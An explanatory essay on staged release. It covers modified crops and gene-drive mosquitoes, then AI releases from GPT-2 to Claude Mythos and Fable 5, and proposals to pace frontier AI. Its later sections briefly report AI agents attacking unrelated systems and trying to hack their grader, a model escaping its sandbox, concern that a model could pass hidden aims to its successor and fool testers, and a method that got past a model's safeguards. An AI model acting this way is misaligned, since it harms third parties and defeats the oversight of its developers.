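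### The step-by-step rule

Under the rule, developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release step by step. They may take the next step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it is safe for people and the environment. No organism should go on sale without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect.

Suppose a company has modified a potato to make starch for paper mills. It first grows the plant in a laboratory and a closed greenhouse, which does not count as a release. To plant a trial field, it must send the national authority a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information, and the company may not plant without written consent. If new evidence of risk appears, the authority can suspend or end the trial. The company would then dig up the potatoes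 and, the next spring, remove any plants growing from tubers it had missed.

To sell the potato, the company must apply again and include the trial results. Other member states can object. Consent lasts at most ten years, and the company must monitor the crop during that time. To continue after that, it must apply for renewal, so even the last stage has a date by which somebody must decide whether to go on.

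The rule has limited legal force. Von Kries and Winter (2011), in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, point out that it appears in the directive's preamble, not its articles, so it guides how authorities interpret the law but is not a separate condition of approval. Austria made it binding in its own law. Von Kries and Winter also found that no authority can order a test solely to inform the next stage. If nobody counted the beetles in a trial field, a company's report that it noticed no harm there is not evidence that the potato is safe for beetles.

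China's 2001 regulation on modified crops sets out three stages of field tests, each larger than the last. But Von Kries and Winter thought it less cautious than European law because its standard for approval was vague. Stages do little good unless someone has also decided what result would stop the process.

### A change that spreads by itself

The potato mostly stays where farmers plant it, and the company can stop selling seed. A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population. A parent normally passes a given version of a gene to about half its offspring, but a drive raises the share to nearly all. Most current designs use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome inherited from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Almost all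 of the mosquito's eggs or sperm then carry the drive.

Researchers hope to use drives against malaria, either by reducing the number of mosquitoes or by making them unable to transmit the parasite. A simple calculation shows how little the size of the first release matters. If a share s of the mosquitoes in an area carry the drive on both chromosomes at the start, then after n generations:

share without the drive = (1 − s)^(2^n)

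This assumes that the drive always copies itself, does its carriers no harm and meets no resistance, and that the mosquitoes mate at random. If 1 mosquito in 100 carries the drive at the start, 15 per cent do after four generations, 72 per cent after seven and 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 2 per cent. If the release is a hundred times smaller, the drive still passes 90 per cent, but seven generations later. Real drives would spread more slowly and might stall, but if a drive succeeds, a smaller release mainly delays its spread.

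A self-sustaining gene drive undermines the step-by-step rule, which depends on small releases staying small. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) notes that such a drive would keep spreading after researchers stopped releasing mosquitoes, and would be hard to remove if it proved harmful. Withdrawing an authority's consent, or letting it expire after ten years, would have no effect on the insects. European law does not govern trials in Africa, where researchers want to use these drives, but African regulators face the same difficulty.

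### Cages, fading strains and islands

The US National Academies' report *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) proposed phased testing, adapted from earlier World Health Organization guidance. Researchers would prepare a plan, work in the laboratory, run a restricted field trial, make a series of open releases and then monitor the results. They would move to the next phase only after meeting thresholds set in advance. The academies concluded that gene drives were not yet ready for release.

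The second edition of the World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends much the same path but makes an exception for drives designed to spread widely. Separate phases may not be possible for these drives after the laboratory, and field testing may instead be a sequence of expanding releases. James and colleagues had reached a similar view and treated the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point. The approach is still gradual, but the hardest decision comes before anyone has observed how the drive behaves in the wild.

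Laboratory tests can answer many questions about modified mosquitoes. According to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, one drive that makes females sterile controlled mosquito populations for a year in large cages built to resemble natural conditions. In a study published in December 2025, a version that also produced mostly male offspring eliminated caged populations. Researchers in Tanzania have tested a different modification against locally circulating malaria parasites. It uses molecules from frogs and honeybees to stop the parasite developing. However, cage tests don't include droughts or migrating mosquitoes, and they can't show effects on animals outside the cage.

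A second remedy is to release mosquitoes whose modification fades out. Some are sterile, so the change dies with them. Others can breed but carry no working drive, or one that stops after a time, and the change becomes rarer in later generations. Researchers can end such a trial by releasing no more mosquitoes. James and colleagues thought these trials could answer specific questions about safety, train staff and give regulators experience. But they warned that even a very similar strain would not have exactly the same environmental effects as one with a lasting drive, because it would be present for less time and in smaller numbers. A trial of a strain that never becomes common cannot show what happens when nearly every mosquito in a region is modified.

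Island trials would test the drive itself, with the sea as a barrier. The University of California Malaria Initiative has prepared for such trials in São Tomé and Príncipe, off the west coast of Africa. Folha de S.Paulo's *Mosquitos geneticamente modificados podem ajudar a controlar doenças como a malária* (2024) reports that the team released 11,000 unmodified mosquitoes dusted with green powder on Príncipe, then caught 253 mosquitoes over ten nights and found powder on 12. A crude estimate of the local population is 11,000 × 253 ÷ 12, or about 230,000, which is too high if many of the dusted mosquitoes had died. Such figures help researchers plan a release and judge how far the insects might travel. The project is still at the research stage, and Téla Nón's *O Programa UCMI em São Tomé e Príncipe* (2026) confirms that it has released no modified mosquitoes there.

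Choosing an island for a trial involves a compromise between containing the drive and measuring its effect on malaria. The National Academies mention uninhabited islands as natural barriers, but a trial on one could not measure malaria in people. Boats and aircraft could carry mosquitoes off an inhabited island, and a few might be enough to start the drive elsewhere. Success on an island with one main malaria mosquito would also be weak evidence about mainland regions where several species transmit the disease.

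| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Can researchers end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in a cage | Whether the drive spreads and has its intended effect | Effects of weather, migration and other wildlife | Yes |
| Sterile males in a village | How the males survive and move | How a modification passes between generations | Yes, it ends when they die |
| Fertile strain without a drive | Whether the modification works in wild offspring | Effects of a change in nearly every mosquito | Yes, it fades |
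| Drive on an inhabited island | Whether the drive spreads in the wild and reduces malaria | Effects among the mainland's species | Perhaps not |

As with staged reforms, researchers must be able to contain each stage and learn from it about the next. The potato trial can meet both conditions if somebody makes the right measurements, because one field of potatoes behaves much like a hundred. With a gene drive, the conditions conflict because the features that make a test safe, such as walls or a modification that fades, prevent the spread that researchers most need to observe.

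A reliable way to undo a drive would ease the conflict. One idea is a reversal drive, a second drive that spreads through the population and overwrites the first. By 2016 researchers had shown this only in the laboratory. A reversal drive would restore the original gene but leave the cutting machinery in the mosquitoes, where it could cause further damage. It would also be another release that nobody could recall. In the recommendations listed in *Gene Drive Briefing Slides Final* (2017), the academies advise researchers and regulators not to rely on a reversal drive as their only protection.

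### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

The best-known attempt to work through the stages in Africa, by Target Malaria, stopped well before any gene-drive mosquitoes were released. Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium led from Imperial College London and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy. It began work with a research institute in Burkina Faso in 2012, and on 1 July 2019 it released sterile genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes that release.

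The next strain was fertile and produced mostly male offspring, which do not bite. It had no drive, so the modification would have disappeared over generations. Target Malaria (2025) says the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release in July 2025, and that an ethics committee and the local communities also agreed. Kupferschmidt reported in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (2025) that the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August.

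One week later the authorities told the team to suspend all work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that officials sealed the facilities, ordered all samples destroyed and used insecticide against the released males. The government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. A coalition of local critics had warned that the effects of the release were unknown and potentially irreversible.

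That warning fits a spreading drive much better than the strain in Souroukoudingan. The results of the release can hardly have prompted the halt either, because the males' first offspring would not have grown up within a week. But the government did not need results to object to the purpose of the work. People who opposed gene drives had good reason to act at this stage, while spraying one village and waiting could still remove the mosquitoes. After a successful drive release, the same order might have closed the laboratory but left the drive in the wild.

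Staging also left the project open to political opposition, and thirteen years of work and a full set of permits did not protect it. The halt was easy to carry out, but it set the researchers back. Ugandan scientists working on the same strain lost the chance to build on the field data, and Nakkazi reports that they expected delays and higher costs.

Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. In Uganda, Target Malaria is studying the male-producing strain indoors and has no releases planned. Its team in Ghana is studying wild mosquitoes and consulting communities and policy-makers. The University of California group has begun work with Equatorial Guinea, and in March 2026 its researchers first visited the country's remote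 island of Annobón, a possible field site.

### The cost of waiting

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and roughly three-quarters of those who died in Africa were children under five. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene Edited Mosquitos* criticizes campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly but not the risks of doing nothing. The World Health Organization likewise advises governments to weigh the risks of a trial against those of current practice, which include disease and insecticide exposure.

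Suppose a drive has a 50 per cent chance of working and, if it works, would prevent a fifth of malaria deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to an average of 61,000 additional deaths (610,000 × 0.2 × 0.5). If a two-year trial with a fading strain helped researchers raise the drive's chance of success to 60 per cent, it would take twelve years for the lives saved by the trial to exceed those lost to the delay. These odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out any harm from the drive, but it shows that researchers have to learn a good deal from an extra stage to justify the wait. James and colleagues listed the delay among the drawbacks of testing a fading strain first.

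The calculation also leaves out the effects of a failed drive. It might leave resistant mosquitoes that make the next attempt harder, or spread into a country that never agreed to it, whose government might then ban the research. People are also dying of malaria because of underfunding, not just delay. In 2024 the world spent 3.9 billion dollars on fighting the disease, against a target of 9.3 billion. More money for nets, medicines and vaccines would save lives during the trials, and governments could withdraw it later.

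## Releasing AI models in stages, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI developers can also release models in stages, but whether they can reverse a stage depends on whether they publish the model's weights. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model over the internet can tighten the rules later or switch the model off. OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, which made the term "staged release" well known, was irreversible because OpenAI published the weights.

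### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model, trained on 8 million web pages, could write a page or more of coherent prose on familiar subjects, though it often needed a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version at first.

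| Month in 2019 | Weights published | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model might help people deceive others on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model like this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

The pauses were meant to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects before the next came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes them as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the full model. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to publish the full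 model.

One of the partners, a team at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies.

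OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If machines wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, and a detector classified 95 per cent of both kinds correctly, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in eleven flagged posts would be a false alarm.

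OpenAI learned most of this from partners who already had the full model, and could have done so without publishing anything. The public stages could mainly show whether people misused the smaller versions. OpenAI found little sign that they did, but it acknowledged that it could not see every threat and that more coherent models would be more tempting to abuse. The lack of misuse of a weak model was therefore poor evidence of how people would use a stronger one.

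Other developers were catching up. Some cooperated, and OpenAI noted in August that the company Hugging Face and a team in Seattle had held back large models of their own. That month, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full-size GPT-2. By November, other groups had published larger models. OpenAI finished its original schedule anyway, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The delay had kept a model the size of the full GPT-2 out of general circulation for about six months.

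Some researchers thought the staged release was a smart precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. The staged release did little to settle the argument, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

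### From the size of the model to the choice of users

In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only over the internet and only to people it had approved. "Staged release" gradually came to mean widening the group of users or the range of permitted uses. A developer might begin with trusted testers, limit how much each person can use the model, and let customers train it further only after watching how they use it.

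A developer that chooses its first users has some power over the feedback it gets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

Hosted access is much easier to withdraw than published weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards in every copy or withdraw the model. It says these options are "lost permanently". AISI also credits open models with benefits, since users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it remaining available.

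Even a hosted release is reversible only while the model's weights remain secret. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, over the internet before it published the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Switching off a hosted model also leaves its past output in circulation. A criminal who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw, and a competitor that collected millions of its answers can still train its own model on them.

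### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI came to defend iterative deployment, a broader policy of releasing successive systems early and often so that developers and society learn from use. In public statements in 2023, it argued that no laboratory can foresee every way people will use or abuse a system, however long it tests. It also argued that a series of modest releases gives the public, businesses and lawmakers time to adjust, which a very powerful system that arrived without warning would not.

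OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the first point. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but reported in 2022 that it also had to deal with abuses it had thought less important, such as spam for dubious medical products. It could change its filters because it ran the model itself, whereas with GPT-2 it could only have published a warning.

Releasing models in stages makes sense if each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, because a mistake then does limited damage and its lessons still apply to the next system. The developer also has to notice misuse and be willing to give up revenue to stop it. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

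The size of each step is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee, because developers do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, went well beyond this trend.

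### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. *The Deferral Trap* notes that the company still published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had discovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

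Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Meanwhile, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model, where failures would do less harm.

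By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, but repairs to those projects went much more slowly.

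| Open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |

By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people responsible for the software, who had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. If the same share of all 6,202 flaws proved serious, there would be nearly 3,900 to fix. Fixing 75 every six or seven weeks, they would need about six years. Anthropic expected the pace to improve, because many of its reports were still recent.

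The repair rate had not improved much by the end of the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws of all kinds in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 that the company said it had found. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent as serious. The ledger omits repairs companies made to their own products, so it understates the project's benefit.

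The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic released too few details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests put Mythos ahead, though they measured simulated attacks as well as finding flaws. His complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose the partners and published most of the totals itself.

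Glasswing changed what Anthropic did next. Finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them, so the company planned to shift its help gradually towards reporting and repairs. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The slow repairs did not delay the public release a week later, because Anthropic had made that release depend on its safeguards against misuse and had set no target for how much software defenders had to fix first.

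### How long the defenders' advantage lasted

In April Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the estimate soon looked too long. Just over three weeks after the announcement, AISI published results for GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, which is too few attempts to rank the two. No earlier model had completed it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

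OpenAI also reserved its less restricted versions for vetted defenders, so GPT-5.5 did not immediately give criminals the same abilities. A comparable model with published weights was the greater danger to the defenders' advantage. AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not show how quickly open-weight models would match Mythos's jump.

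The first sign came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that the model completed the 32-step attack once in 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then published the weights.

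Selected defenders therefore had only a few months before anyone with enough computing power could run a model that occasionally completed the attack, although the strongest abilities remained restricted for longer. The simulation had no defenders or alarms, so success in it does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

### One model under two names

Anthropic next divided access by subject. On 9 June it released the same model with two different sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 to the public and as Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 answered questions about hacking. When someone asked Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, a separate program called a classifier usually passed the request to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

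This arrangement let Anthropic sell the model widely without offering everyone its most dangerous skills. The release also came sooner than Anthropic had suggested. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from that position to a public launch. Anthropic could cite new tests in which people paid to look for weaknesses had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole range of forbidden abilities. But AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

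| Date in 2026 | Step | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations | Anthropic's own tests of its hacking skills |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Partners' results and the backlog of repairs |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public | New classifiers |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An order from the American government |
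| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The government lifts the order after Anthropic adds a classifier |

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody. A developer cannot do this after publishing a model's weights. The recall disrupted customers, but they could still use Anthropic's older models, and nobody had relied on Fable 5 for long. If customers had been using it for several years, the same order might have stopped work in hospitals and banks.

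The two sides disagreed about whether the recall was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. If those comparisons, which Anthropic ran itself, are right, the method revealed a gap in the safeguards but gave attackers nothing new.

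The episode still led to a specific repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but caused more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The repair is good evidence for learning from use, since thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not led to it. It is weaker evidence that a public release was necessary, because Amazon was already a Glasswing partner and could have tested Fable 5 for a few more weeks before the public got access.

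Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic split its next release as well, into a public Fable 5.1 and a restricted Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, so it no longer divided users only into trusted and untrusted.

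In September, OpenAI instead shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, a test result clearly stopped the next step. No test result stopped any of GPT-2's stages, and only a government order stopped Fable 5. Cancelling Astra before release also caused little disruption, since there were no customers to cut off.

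### The gap between a company's models and the public's

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on a blog run by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that companies should delay public release only if they also slow down development and their own use. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it and 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out.

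The essay mainly warns about companies' increasing use of AI to build better AI. If a model does most of the research on its successor, it may pass on any hidden aims of its own, or its loyalty to a few people at the top of the company. A safety check just before the successor's public release would then come too late, because the successor might be able to fool the testers and the company would be under great pressure to sell it. Outsiders would have had little chance to notice the problem earlier, since they would have seen only older models.

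Even a short delay can leave a considerable gap. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking before Mythos, and a company always releases its models 15 weeks late, the public's models can complete tasks only about 60 per cent as long as the company's newest models can. Lawmakers and independent researchers would then be judging AI by systems that the company had already surpassed. Sharing a model with selected partners helps, but according to the essay it brings only part of the benefit of a public release.

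The main reply is that if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws as the defenders, and the repair figures suggest that many of those flaws would have stayed open for months. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that the benefit over one to five years is doubtful, because wider access also helps defenders and a long delay may end in a sudden jump that nobody has prepared for. It also rated the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low.

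Wider access did help some defenders. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They were mostly fixing their own code, which is easier than persuading volunteers to fix theirs. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but nobody can protect a population exposed to a new virus that quickly, so the case for holding back is stronger for help with dangerous viruses than for help with programming.

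The release of Fable 5 meets part of the objection by giving the public most of the model while blocking its most dangerous uses. Independent researchers can study how it reasons, works and misbehaves in most subjects, but not the blocked ones. This approach shortens the hidden period only if the safeguards are ready when the model is, and in 2026 Anthropic needed months to prepare them. A company can also narrow the gap by slowing its own work. Anthropic began to do this in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model and paused general releases.

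## Proposals to slow or stage the arrival of much stronger AI

A company can use a withheld model to build the next one, so several proposals go further than staged release. They would slow the development of stronger AI, or postpone lasting decisions that its arrival could force people to make. Most concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Their supporters fear that nobody could switch off such a system or undo what it had done, so people would have to correct their mistakes before it arrived.

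| Proposal | What it would hold back | What it would keep open |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Training new models and using them in AI research | The chance to fix or discard a model before others depend on it |
| Radical optionality | Heavy regulation | Governments' ability to act quickly once they know more |
| The long reflection | Decisions that would bind all later generations | Humanity's choice of its long-term future |
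| Bostrom's timing argument | Mainly the last step, full deployment | The chance to test a finished system before relying on it |

### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

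He thought that a pause in 2023, when some researchers wanted one, would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is an example of dependent learning. Just as the oil company has to drill to learn what is there, researchers find out how a stronger system behaves mostly by building one. By 2026, he thought, they had models worth studying but too little time to study them, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

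*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend that period. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the government could also block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

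Anthropic took smaller steps on its own. It adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the training delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

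The wait before using a model for research does the most to keep mistakes reversible. If testers find a hidden flaw on the tenth day, the company can retrain or delete the model before any later model depends on it. If they find the flaw after the model has spent six months writing code and preparing training data for its successor, the company has to work out what else the flaw has affected. The benefit depends on how much testers can learn in 14 days, which is a short time.

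### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used this model to estimate what each measure would achieve. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and the figures for waits assume that companies apply the waits to every new model.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
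|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because staff and existing AI models keep finding better methods during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can be better than the one planned for November.

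Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. If the delay scaled in proportion from the 60-day estimate, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days for every model. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce the year or two of delay he hoped for.

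However, days of delay are an incomplete measure. If a thief copies a model's weights, the company can never get them back, so six weeks spent closing security holes may be worth far more than the two or three days of delay in the forecast. The forecasts also rest on one group's model of a process that has barely begun.

Others want a full stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone who suggests slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology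 first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

No law required any of Anthropic's steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Its author believes a delay happened, because Anthropic mentioned one in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities.

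Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. The company removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *TIME* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development only if it both led the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

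Anthropic kept its old commitment for 29 months. One company's reversal is limited evidence, but Anthropic had been among the strongest advocates of such promises, so other companies' pledges are unlikely to be more reliable. This is the time inconsistency that Martinelli and Tommasi described. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic did delay training. A voluntary pause seems to depend much more on what a company's leaders think at the time than on what they promised earlier.

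OpenAI's experience is similar. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, describes a pause in September that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They complain that they must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

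### Thresholds instead of dates

Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. A fixed wait would end even if nobody was satisfied with the safeguards. Thresholds are closer to true staging because developers can't pass them until someone decides that the conditions have been met.

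OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a way to measure them. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss, assuming natural logarithms, is the model's average error on text it did not see in training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the losses at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear.

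| Loss | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge at the level shown in the last row, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He admits that the earlier ones would also have been hard to predict. Developers can use a limit on perplexity to decide when to pause and examine a model, but not to predict what they will find after they continue.

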